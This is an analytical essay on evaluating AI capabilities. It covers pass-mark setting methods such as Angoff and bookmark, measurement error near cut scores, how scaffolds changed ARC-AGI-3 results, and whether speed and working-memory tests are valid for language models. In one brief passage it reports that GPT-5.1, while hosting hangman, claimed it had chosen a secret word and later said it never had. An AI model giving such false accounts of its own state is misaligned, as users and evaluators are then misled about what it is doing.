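Educational testers have worked on this problem for decades, and they separate two things that the scheme does not distinguish. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) quotes the measurement specialist Michael Kane, who distinguished a performance standard, the minimum level of competence for some purpose, from a passing score, the point on the scale that represents it. In *A Definition of AGI*, the performance standard is the proficiency of a well-educated adult, and 85% on PIQA is a passing score. Standard setting is the process of translating a performance standard into a passing score.

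The best-known procedure for setting a pass mark is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* explains it step by step and suggests using 10 to 15 judges. The judges first agree on what a borderline test taker is like, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates the probability that such a person would answer each question correctly, and adds up the estimates. A judge who gives five questions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 has a pass mark of 3.1 out of 5, or 62%. The judges discuss their disagreements, often look at how real people did on the questions, and revise their estimates. The final mark is typically the average across judges. If they have judged well, a borderline person has about a 50% chance of passing.

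In the bookmark method, judges get a booklet with the questions ordered from easiest to hardest and place a marker where they think a borderline person's chance of a correct answer drops below about two in three. They don't have to estimate a probability for every question. The simplest item response model then converts the marker into an ability. A 67% chance requires an ability 0.71 units above the question's difficulty, since ln(0.67/0.33) ≈ 0.71. Some testers prefer a 50% chance, which requires an ability equal to the difficulty, so the same bookmark gives a lower pass mark. Zhou and colleagues similarly defined a system's level on their general scales as the point where it succeeds half the time.

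Both methods produce an estimate, and another panel would produce a different one. Suppose 12 judges set marks with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The standard error of their average is 6/√12, or about 1.7 points, so a similar second panel could easily set a mark 3 points higher or lower. Tavakol et al. point out in *Intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* that a pass mark is an observed score, with both random and systematic error. Adding judges reduces only the random error. As an example of systematic error, Zieky and Perie warn that judges who see the correct answers may think the questions are easier than they are, which would raise the whole panel's mark. They also say that no "true" cut score exists.

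### Pass marks for machines

Hendrycks and colleagues report no panel, no definition of a borderline adult and no standard error for any of their marks. Many of the marks are round numbers, such as the 80% required on all five visual reasoning benchmarks. The benchmarks range from folding shapes in the mind to reading clock faces, and 80% can represent the same level of skill on all of them only if they are equally hard.

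Borrowing a mark from a human exam is more defensible, because the exam's makers have already decided what a pass means. One example in the scheme is the top score on Advanced Placement exams. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) compares language models' scores with the 70% threshold commonly used for one set of professional certificates, and treats reaching it as performance comparable to a minimally qualified candidate's. The study also covers certificates from a second organisation, which has no fixed threshold and changes the mark from one version of the exam to the next, depending on difficulty. An evaluator who writes new questions for those exams would also need a new mark.

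Among machine benchmarks, the medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to standard setting. It contains 2,500 clinical cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. To set the pass mark, physicians answered 285 of the cases and other physicians graded the answers against the same criteria. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the pass mark became 10. A system that meets nine or fewer criteria on a case gets no credit for it. Above that, credit rises steadily from about 5% for 10 criteria to about 52% for 20 and 100% for all 30.

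The 11 models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but they scored between 17.8% and 32.9% under the new pass mark.

Zheng and colleagues cite the borderline-group method, in which judges identify people who are only just adequate and the evaluator uses their median score, but they instead used the average score of all the physicians' answers. The median answer met only nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have earned no credit. That is odd for a mark meant to show adequate coverage, and it probably happened because doctors don't spell out everything a checklist contains. Zheng and colleagues call the mark an anchor for coverage, not a threshold for clinical safety. Still, they tested people on the same cases, published the spread of their scores and checked how nearby marks would change the results, which is much more than most benchmark builders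 do.

### Luck near the mark

Even a well-justified mark misclassifies some systems, because a test includes only a sample of the questions an evaluator could have asked. Suppose the mark is 85% on a test of 500 questions, and a system would answer 83% correctly in the long run. Its score on one test has a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17 / 500), or about 1.7 percentage points. The mark is 2 points, or 1.2 standard errors, above 83%, so the system passes about 12% of the time. The table gives approximate chances of passing for other systems and for a shorter test, assuming that the questions are independent.

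| Long-run accuracy | Chance of passing with 500 questions | Chance of passing with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1% | 15% |
| 83% | 12% | 30% |
| 85% | 50% | 50% |
| 87% | 91% | 72% |
| 89% | Over 99% | 90% |

Retries make this worse. If the developer of the 83% system tests it on three fresh sets of 500 questions and reports the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 32%.

Under the 1999 edition of the professional standards for educational testing, quoted by Cizek and colleagues, test makers should report the standard error near each cut score and estimate the percentage of examinees who would get the same classification if they took the test twice. The 83% system would get the same classification on two tests about 79% of the time. An evaluator could calculate such figures for every benchmark in a scheme with very little extra work.

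Rules that combine several tests can increase the effect of luck. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of five required tests, and the results are independent, it passes all five 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. To pass all five 90% of the time, it would need about a 98% chance on each. The "one task" half of the perception rule is too lenient instead. A system with only a 10% chance of passing each of the five tasks by luck would pass at least one 41% of the time, and earn two points. Real results are rarely independent, since a system that is good at one visual task tends to be good at others, so the true figures would be less extreme.

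Zieky and Perie call the requirement to pass every part conjunctive scoring, and contrast it with compensatory scoring, in which a strong part can make up for a weak one. They consider compensatory scoring generally more reliable, because under a conjunctive rule who passes depends on the least reliable part. But they think compensation makes no sense for some subjects, since reading English well can't make up for being unable to speak it. A similar argument could support requiring a system to pass all five visual tests if each measured a separate skill that every adult needs. However, a system that rotates and folds shapes perfectly seems to deserve some credit for visual reasoning even if it misreads clocks.

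Each question can also have its own pass mark, because language models may answer the same question differently each time. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) compares several definitions of passing a question asked 100 times. The strictest requires 100 correct answers, a looser one requires a majority, and PASS@100, a common measure in computer science, requires only one. A system with a 60% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would pass practically no questions under the strictest definition, about 97% under the majority rule, and practically all under PASS@100. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how many attempts a system gets.

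### What the steps hide

Suppose a developer releases six versions of a model, and an evaluator measures each version's percentile on matrix puzzles described in words. The percentiles below are invented, but the credit follows the real rule.

| Version | Percentile among people | Credit out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10th | 0 |
| 2 | 30th | 0 |
| 3 | 49th | 0 |
| 4 | 51st | 1 |
| 5 | 89th | 1 |
| 6 | 91st | 2 |

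The two large improvements, from the 10th to the 49th percentile and from the 51st to the 89th, earn no credit. All the credit goes to two improvements of two percentile points each, although gains that small could be noise. Someone who saw only the last column would attribute the progress to the wrong releases.

The scheme's largest jump of this kind is in the rule for made-up answers, which is worth four points. GPT-5 was far above the rule's 5% limit on SimpleQA. A successor that cut the rate to 6% would be far more trustworthy but would still score zero, while one that reached 4.9% would get all four points, more than GPT-5 earned for speed.

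Burnell and colleagues avoid these cliffs by reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms, so the six versions would get 10, 30, 49, 51, 89 and 91. But percentiles hide some progress too. A system that does worse than everyone in the sample stays at zero until it overtakes somebody, and one that beats everyone can't rise any further. Readers may also bring the cliffs back by treating a percentile, such as the median, as a pass mark. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample across the board. If a system has a 90% chance of scoring above the median on each faculty, and the results are independent, it would meet that description only 35% of the time.

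### When a step is reasonable

With steps, a grader can apply a fixed score without testing any people. Steps also avoid suggesting more precision than the data support. If the sample is small, the difference between the 53rd and 56th percentiles means very little, and giving both systems one point makes readers less likely to interpret it. Zieky and Perie similarly recommend no more than three or four performance levels, because more are difficult to tell apart. The three bands for matrix puzzles fit that advice.

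Pass marks reduce the error in credit to zero for most systems but increase it to a whole point or more for those near a mark. Publishing the underlying score next to the credit would remove most of this problem, and the grader already has that score.

The choice of pass mark also needs a reason, which depends on the claim being made. The average adult's score is a sensible mark for the claim that a system matches a typical well-educated adult. If the claim is that the system *has* the ability, that mark is too high, because about half of the adults would fail. Under the matrix-puzzle rule, the lower half of the comparison group would earn no points for induction, though nobody thinks that half of adults lack it. An Angoff panel would instead estimate the score of a person who only just has the ability, and would almost certainly set a lower mark.

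Evidence from outside the test can also support a mark. The 1999 standards call for such evidence where feasible, and Kampa et al. (2019) describe a validity study of this general kind, which examined how well the cut scores on a science test support the interpretations people give them. For a working memory rating, an evaluator could plot systems' scores against how often they lose track of long assignments. If failures are common below 80% and rare above it, 80% is a meaningful mark. If failures instead decline smoothly as scores rise, no mark stands out, and a continuous score would be more useful to readers.

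The pass mark also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Zieky and Perie give the example of a licensing test for airline pilots, where passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse than the reverse. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) proposes turning an organisation's aversion to risk into a statistical confidence level and deriving the threshold from that. This makes the reasoning explicit, but the threshold still depends on the statistical model used. In one of the paper's examples, three models gave thresholds of 0.54, 0.56 and 0.60 at the same 80% confidence level.

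The same idea works for an ordinary benchmark. Suppose the level that matters is 85% and the test has 500 questions. An employer who wants to be about 95% sure that a system is above that level should require a score of at least 87.6%, or 438 correct answers. Someone assessing whether a system could be dangerous worries instead about underestimating it, and should assume that it has the skill unless it scores below about 82.4%, or 412 correct answers.

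## Which tools, scaffolds and memory aids are allowed

A pass mark is unclear unless the test conditions are specified. According to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. If the pass mark were 80%, the model would pass only with the adapted setup.

The setups differ in their scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory or retries. Evaluators disagree about whether a rating should cover the scaffold as well as the model. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly want to know what a model can do without a scaffold, while Burnell and colleagues want to rate the whole system that people use.

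### Taking the aids away

Hendrycks and colleagues have the grader turn off search and other tools when testing commonsense, arithmetic and whether a system makes up facts. Otherwise a system could solve the arithmetic problems with a calculator or look up the answers to SimpleQA. The grader leaves search on for current affairs, presumably because a model's training data end before the events.

To test long-term storage, the grader gives the system some information, then starts a new session with tools turned off and checks what the system remembers. In one example, the user asks for an address mentioned earlier that day. The new session is needed because in the old one the model could simply read the address from its input.

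Most of these rules suit the abilities being tested. The rule for current affairs is odd, because a system that finds the president's name online shows that it can search but gets credit for general knowledge.

The rules reflect a wider worry about what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to make up for a serious weakness elsewhere. One of the two they discuss is feeding a model huge amounts of text to make up for its missing long-term memory storage. They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and won't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

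The other contortion is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and answers from them. This reduces made-up facts, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it hides the model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training and its lack of an up-to-date store of its own experiences. Even when the search covers a user's private documents, they regard it as fetching facts from a database and no substitute for learning. They fear that people who mistake these workarounds for real abilities will misjudge how soon AGI will arrive.

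This argument combines two claims. The first is that the workarounds perform badly over long periods. If so, a test lasting several weeks would show this without a ban. The second is that looking something up isn't remembering it, however well it works. Only this second claim gives the grader a reason to ban the workarounds.

That second claim is hard to apply consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module, such as a small set of extra weights that a developer attaches to a model and keeps adjusting as new experiences come in. They would therefore accept an add-on that changes the model's weights, but not one that saves text for the model to read later. That distinction is about how the memory works, which Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore.

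### Rating the whole system

Burnell and colleagues would rate an AI system as a whole, including its built-in instructions, tools and any ability to call other AI systems. They expect separating the model from the rest to become less and less practical, because companies often don't disclose how a system works and its parts may not be separable. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product performs. They add that the human brain also has modules with different functions.

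Burnell and colleagues admit that when a model is tested with a scaffold, the intelligence credited to it depends on that scaffold. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures only its ability to search. They call these issues thorny and would settle them test by test, as long as the people in the comparison group have the same tools as the system.

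Giving people the same tools as a system can lower the system's rating even when its score rises. In the invented history quiz, a system scored 65 and beat 84% of adults. Suppose that with search the adults average 85, with a standard deviation of 8, and the system scores 89. The system now beats only about 69% of adults, because search helped them more.

The emphasis on built-in tools also gives developers some control over the rating. A company could add a calculator to its product, and a system that had failed arithmetic would then pass with the same model. That result is right for someone choosing a product, since the calculator will be there when they use it, but it would mislead someone tracking progress in models.

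### How much the scaffold changes a score

ARC-AGI-3 is useful for studying scaffold effects because a player learns the rules of each game over many moves and has to remember them. ARC Prize now runs it with two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The other uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations.

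OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these rules matter. In July, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the private games, so they looked at how it played. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages.

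The researchers kept Sol's reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%, so Sol went from about a quarter of the human score to about four-fifths.

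OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found similar effects when it tested later models itself. The first row below comes from OpenAI's own test, and the GPT-6 row shows the best score ARC Prize recorded with each setup. The remaining figures come from Faisal, except Fable's 97.7%, which is in ARC Prize's results table and presumably reflects the developer's features.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup with the developer's features |
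|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The ranking changes between setups, as well as the scores. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup but trails it by 2 on the other setup. Google's Argon is 20 points behind Astra on the standard setup but nearly equal to it in the last column.

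ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and never fell below 96.7% with OpenAI's features. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the gap between the setups was still more than 60 points. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from how the software handles the history of the game.

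These results are also relevant to the criticism that such workarounds are inefficient. In games that Astra solved with both setups, the runs with OpenAI's features were about 3.7 times as fast and used roughly half as many tokens. However, the other setup makes the model rediscover things, and a game is far shorter than the weeks of work that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

It isn't obvious which setup makes the comparison with people fairer. A human player remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so a model whose reasoning is discarded has a disadvantage that no human player had. But the people in ARC Prize's study had no scratch pad, while the standard setup lets a model keep written notes. ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Decoder agrees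 with OpenAI that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model, but notes that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test the model alone.

Even the standard setup doesn't isolate the model, because someone had to decide what to keep and discard. Isolating many commercial models may be impossible. ARC Prize can preserve Astra's private reasoning between moves but can't read it, which supports Burnell and colleagues' point about undisclosed parts.

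All of these figures come from one benchmark, which depends unusually heavily on memory between steps. These features should have little effect on scores for a matrix puzzle that a system answers in a single reply, because there is nothing to carry forward.

### One assistant, three ratings of its memory

The choice of rules matters most for memory over several days. Suppose that on Monday a user tells an assistant 40 facts, including an address, a grocery list and how they like their reports formatted. On Thursday an evaluator opens a new session and asks for all 40.

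The evaluator could ban saved notes, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, or leave on a product feature that writes notes during each conversation and supplies them in the next. The evaluator could also add something better, such as a searchable record of everything the user said. In the table, which uses invented numbers, people recall an average of 24 facts without notes (standard deviation 6) and 37 with a notebook (standard deviation 2).

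| Condition for the assistant | Facts recalled | Share of people without notes it beats | Share of people with a notebook it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes banned | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Notes built into the product | 30 | 84% | Under 1% |
| Searchable record added by the evaluator | 36 | 98% | 31% |

The same assistant can be rated as having no memory, a good memory or a nearly unbeatable one, depending on which aids are allowed. Burnell and colleagues would leave the assistant's built-in notes on and give people a notebook, so that both have the same tools. The assistant then does worse than almost everyone, although it recalls more than most people can unaided. With notebooks allowed, the test mostly measures how well the assistant and the people take notes.

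The right condition depends on the claim being made. Banning notes suits the claim that the model itself learns from experience. Allowing the built-in notes suits a claim about what customers will get. Adding the record shows what a skilled developer could build with the model, which also matters to anyone worried about misuse. ARC Prize has a similar third condition, in which Astra could write and run its own code. Astra built maps, planners and prediction checkers for the games, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

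The evaluator can also ask questions that are harder to answer from notes, instead of banning notes. Notes contain only what the note-taker chose to write down. A system that keeps only short summaries can easily save an address or a grocery list, but it would have trouble answering a question about a passing remark or the layout of a design that the user showed once. The user could change the address on Wednesday to test whether the assistant drops the old one. The evaluator could also repeat the test after a day, a week and a month of conversations. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that workarounds fail as material accumulates, the assistant's score should fall faster than people's scores.

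It also helps to ask a few questions straight away on Monday, because a zero on Thursday doesn't show whether the system lost the information or never took it in. Burnell and colleagues count the first as a failure of memory and the second as a failure of learning.

### What a report has to disclose

A rating means little unless readers know the test conditions, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show which conditions matter. The report should name the exact model and its level of reasoning effort. It should also state what the system carried over between requests and sessions, what happened when its history became too long, which tools were on, and whether each tool was part of the product or added by the evaluator. If the report compares the system with people, it should list their tools too.

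ARC Prize's testing policy is a reasonable example to follow. Tools are off by default, and any exception must appear in the run's published settings. ARC Prize keeps web search off partly because a model's searches could leak private questions onto the internet.

The report should also disclose whether anyone tuned the scaffold on the test itself. According to Noqta, a technology site, a scaffold built around particular public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, prohibits scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

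Without these details, readers can easily mistake a change of setup for progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that the AGI era had arrived. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, that score suggests a gain of 92 points in under two months. But the 7.8% came from the standard setup, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like gain was about 55 points, which is still very large.

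ARC Prize will now report both setups, labeled separately. This is expensive for long interactive tests, since GPT-6 Astra's best run with OpenAI's features cost about $19,000 on top of the standard run. It would cost much less in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, where a grader could repeat only the nine storage tasks with the product's own notes turned on and report that score beside the zero.

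## What speed and working memory tasks measure in a machine

A person taking a memory test hears a list once and has to remember it, whereas a language model still has the list in its input when the question comes, even if tools and saved notes are banned. Speed tests have a similar problem, because a model's answer time also depends on the servers and the network that deliver the answer.

### Why the tasks are informative in people

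On average, people can repeat about seven digits in order and about five in reverse, according to norms cited in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025). These limits are low enough for an examiner to reach within minutes, and they differ from person to person. Another common test is the n-back task, in which a person sees a stream of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. Performance falls steeply as *n* grows, and the usual human limit is about three.

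*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) describes a theory that working memory capacity depends on how well a person uses attention to keep some information active and suppress the rest, so the limit is not specific to memory. That would help explain why people with a larger working memory also tend to reason better, since solving a matrix puzzle means keeping one rule in mind while looking for another. Even in people, the n-back task does not measure working memory alone. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) notes that decades of research trace the scores to several components, including the strategy a person chooses.

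Speed tests use tasks so easy that nearly everyone gets them right. In the flanker task, a person responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores its neighbours. People typically take 300 to 500 milliseconds, and they are right about 93% to 96% of the time even when the neighbours call for a different response. The differences between people therefore show up in their response times. These differences are informative because everyone takes the test with similar eyes, hands and nervous systems. People who are quick on such tasks also tend to do somewhat better on reasoning tests.

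### What sets a machine's speed

Machines don't share equipment in this way. Roughly, a model's answer time is

*T* = *d* + (*h* + *a*) / *r*

where *d* is a fixed delay for the network, the queue at the server and processing the prompt, *h* is the number of tokens of private reasoning, *a* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *r* is how many tokens the model writes per second. The model and its hardware together set *r*, while the length of *h* depends on how the model goes about the problem.

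Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with the average well-educated adult on all ten of their speed tests, but they give no human times, so the grader has to find or measure them. The formula gives the values in the last column below.

| Speed test | Example | What mostly sets a model's time |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual search | Find the pairs of numbers that add up to 10 | Length of the private reasoning |
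| Perceptual comparison | Spot mismatched names in two lists | Length of the private reasoning |
| Reading | Take in a 100,000-token prompt | Hardware and server load |
| Writing | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | Hardware and server load |
| Number facility | Compute 9 × 10 × 11 | Length of the private reasoning |
| Simple reaction | Say "beep" on hearing the letter Q | Fixed delay, and whether the interface lets the model speak while it listens |
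| Choice reaction | Answer L or R to an arrow | Fixed delay |
| Inspection | Say which of several images contains a bell | Fixed delay and image processing |
| Comparison | Say which is larger, 5.11 or 5.9 | Fixed delay and any private reasoning |
| Pointer fluency | Close all the tabs in a browser with the mouse | Interface, for example whether each click needs a new request |

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and has to answer L or R to show which way an arrow points, which takes one token. Suppose also that people take about as long as they do on the flanker task. On a busy shared server with a fixed delay of 0.6 seconds, the model answers in 0.61 seconds, which is slower than people. On a dedicated machine nearby with a delay of 0.15 seconds, it answers in 0.16 seconds, which is faster. If it first writes 200 tokens of private reasoning on that machine, it takes 2.16 seconds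 and is slower again.

Hendrycks and colleagues count this reasoning against the time limit. This is fair to users, who have to wait for it, and it stops a system from taking longer to improve its accuracy on a test meant to measure speed. But the same product can then get different speed ratings depending on its reasoning setting.

The formula explains much of why GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned speed points only for reading, writing and arithmetic. Reading and writing involve a lot of text, which models process far faster than people do, while a model's time on a reaction test is almost entirely the fixed delay. Companies can also produce more text overall by having a server handle many users' requests together, but each user may then wait longer for an answer to begin. An operator could therefore change a model's speed profile without changing the model.

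Hendrycks and colleagues define reading speed as the rate of reading "with full comprehension", but one test they suggest measures the delay before the first output token on a 100,000-token prompt, which doesn't measure comprehension. The prompt is roughly 75,000 words, which would take an adult about five hours to read at 240 words a minute. A system that starts answering within a few minutes is far faster, so almost any system would pass. A provider that has kept a processed copy of the same prompt from an earlier request can also skip most of the work, which shortens the delay even though the model has read nothing new. Their other example is better because it gives the system 60 seconds with a passage and then asks what "feelies" are.

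Time limits also affect points outside the speed domain. The six points for retrieval fluency compare the system with people on timed tasks, typically lasting 60 seconds, so up to 16 of the 100 points depend on speed. One of the six is for a Stroop effect under 90 milliseconds. When word and colour conflict, people mostly still name the right colour but take longer. A model that replies with a single word takes about as long whether it is right or wrong, so it could have an effect of nearly zero and pass while often naming the wrong colour, as the models in *CogBattery* did. A model that reasons longer when word and colour conflict could get every answer right but exceed the limit by several seconds.

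A 90-millisecond difference between two kinds of trial is hard to measure over a network. If response times vary between requests with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, a modest figure chosen for illustration, then 50 trials of each kind give a standard error of 200 × √(2/50), or 40 milliseconds. The measured difference could plausibly be 80 milliseconds too high or too low.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because of these outside influences, but they accept that it is at least partly cognitive, since the time someone needs to solve a problem depends on their strategy and on how well they connect the problem to what they know. They want evaluators to measure speed for every faculty because a correct answer can come too late. A self-driving car has to identify a hazard quickly, and a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one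 that takes six hours.

Reporting a time next to each score seems better than giving a separate speed rating, which mixes the model's efficiency with its owner's spending on servers. The time shows users how fast the system will be for them. An evaluator interested in the cognitive part of speed could also report how many tokens the system used. A model that solves a puzzle in 200 tokens has found a shorter solution than one that needs 2,000, whatever hardware they run on.

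### Span tasks when the list stays in view

Memory span is easier to misinterpret than speed, because the test looks the same for a person and a model. De Langis and colleagues gave six open-weight models lists of 7 to 50 digits, with 30 variations of the wording and layout. All six repeated even the 50-digit lists almost perfectly, so their forward span is more than seven times the human average. But the digits were in the prompt, and the models only had to copy them.

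Repeating the digits in reverse was harder, and the smaller models became less accurate beyond 15 to 20 digits. De Langis and colleagues conclude that models have strong short-term memory and weaker working memory. The models' working memory is weaker only relative to their own forward span, since 15 digits is still about three times what people manage.

Hou and colleagues found a different pattern in the 54 models of *CogBattery*. The models were better than people at recalling nine digits in order (75% correct against 33%) but much worse at recalling only three digits in reverse (61% against 96%). It would be very odd for a person to remember nine digits and fail to reverse three. Many of these models are small, and they had to answer at once in a fixed format, which may explain why they did worse than the models de Langis and colleagues tested. In both studies, the models had trouble rearranging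 the digits but not keeping them. Hou and colleagues do not call their results estimates of capacity, because the earlier material stayed visible to the models.

Comparing models with human norms makes the problem worse. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) adapted the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard individually administered test, for language models. It turned the working memory subtests into written prompts, including digit span, which has forward, backward and sorted recall. The norms for digit span come from people who heard an examiner read the digits aloud once. A model that scores at a high percentile has outperformed people who, unlike the model, couldn't look back at the list.

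The list tasks used by Hendrycks and colleagues have the same weakness. In one, the system starts with 10, 20 and 30, appends 40 and reverses the list. GPT-4 already had both points for textual working memory in 2023, so GPT-5 could not improve on its score. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a much harder benchmark with very long sequences but deliberately keep their own sequences short. A short list tests working memory in people because memory limits their performance, but for a model that can see the list, it mostly tests whether the model can follow simple editing instructions.

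### N-back, misread instructions and misread letters

Early n-back results seemed to show that models have a human-like limit on working memory. The 2023 study of ChatGPT found that GPT-3.5 got sharply worse between 1-back and 3-back, and concluded that its capacity was about three, similar to that of people.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected the models had misunderstood the task. They reused the same 24-letter sequences but had each model name the earlier letter before saying whether it matched, so they could see which letter it had looked up. Every model was perfect at 1-back. The table shows how often four of them named the right letter on the harder versions.

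| Model | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 93% |

On the 2-back task, Qwen nearly always gave the letter one place back, so it was doing 1-back accurately. When the researchers gave it short practice sequences with feedback, as an examiner would with a person, it still couldn't get two answers in a row right within ten attempts. Gemma usually started with the right task and drifted to 1-back about halfway through, and it drifted more when the researchers planted 1-back errors in its earlier answers. Neither pattern shows that the model's memory is too small.

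Llama did the task as instructed, and Hu and Lewis raised *n* to 10. After worked examples of increasing difficulty, it judged matches correctly 85% of the time at 10-back, well beyond what people can do. However, only 8 of the 24 letters were matches, so a system that always answered "different" would score 67%. The better evidence is that Llama named the right letter 72% of the time. In the dual n-back test in *A Definition of AGI*, a system follows a visual and an auditory stream at once and earns a point for 85% at 2-back. How hard that score is to reach also depends on how many of the items are matches.

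Later studies found that models still make mistakes on n-back when given instructions and examples. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, examined the internals of 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models got worse as *n* grew and, like people, were prone to lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby position instead of the one *n* back. At 2-back, the models wrongly answered "match" to 79% of lures that matched a letter next to the correct position, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

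Gong compared two explanations for the models' errors. A model might fail to locate the right letter because its attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier parts of the text, spreads to neighbouring positions. Or it might locate the letter, but the other letters might interfere with its decision. When models missed a real match, the parts that carry out the task had attended elsewhere only 7% to 16% of the time. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activity could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the model's own answers were barely better than chance.

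Gong then changed the models directly and measured the effect with *d'*, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, where 0 means chance. Sharpening the models' attention raised *d'* by only about 0.05. Removing half of the information about the identity of the other letters raised it by a median of 0.60, and the largest model then did better at 3-back than it had at 2-back without the change. The models therefore had the information they needed but used it poorly.

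Gong considers this consistent with theories that human working memory is also limited by interference, which supports keeping the human label. The *CogBattery* results are a reason for caution. Its models were also more likely to say "match" to lures than to other letters, but they accepted 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. That is far above the 4% in Gong's models, probably because Gong showed the correct answers to earlier letters and adjusted each model's threshold for saying "match". An evaluator could rate the same models very differently depending on which version of the task they used.

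### Designs that restore a load

Models can look back at earlier text, so an evaluator can test their memory by asking about something that isn't written down. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether it was a particular number. They repeated this 200 times for each of the ten numbers. If a model picks a number beforehand and answers honestly, its "yes" rates for the ten questions should add up to 1, since exactly one number is right each time. Nine of the models almost always said no, so their totals were zero or close to it.

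Two models had totals close to 1, but this may be a coincidence. One of them, a version of GPT-4o, had a total of 2.18 when the range was changed to three numbers and about 0 when it was changed to forty. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 hosted a game, said it had chosen a secret five-letter word, and ruled out the letter A. Asked to be honest, it replied that it had never chosen a word. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the number game results.

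Huang and colleagues also asked two models to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and answered all 250 consistently in 13.5% of games. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden choice of object. But in a control where they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in nearly three-quarters of the games, so much of the failure must come from something other than memory.

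Interference can also make looking back difficult. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates that kept changing the values of the same items, then asked for the latest values. Although the right answers came just before the question, accuracy fell towards zero, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. The models' errors were values that later updates had replaced. Telling the models to ignore the earlier input helped little. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) notes that people tested straight after a list usually favour the most recent items, so one would not expect a person to make these errors.

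The clearest evidence comes from tasks that require a model to update something many times. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind *CogBattery*, listed the points held by three people, followed by a series of gains, losses and transfers. In one item, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, then loses 2 and then 3, so he ends with 12. The 18 models had to reply with only the final number. The list stayed visible, but the models had almost no room to write down running totals.

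| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One update | 84.9% |
| Three to seven updates, final number only | 31.7% |
| 100 updates, final number only | 0.8% |
| Three to seven updates, with written steps | 88.0% |

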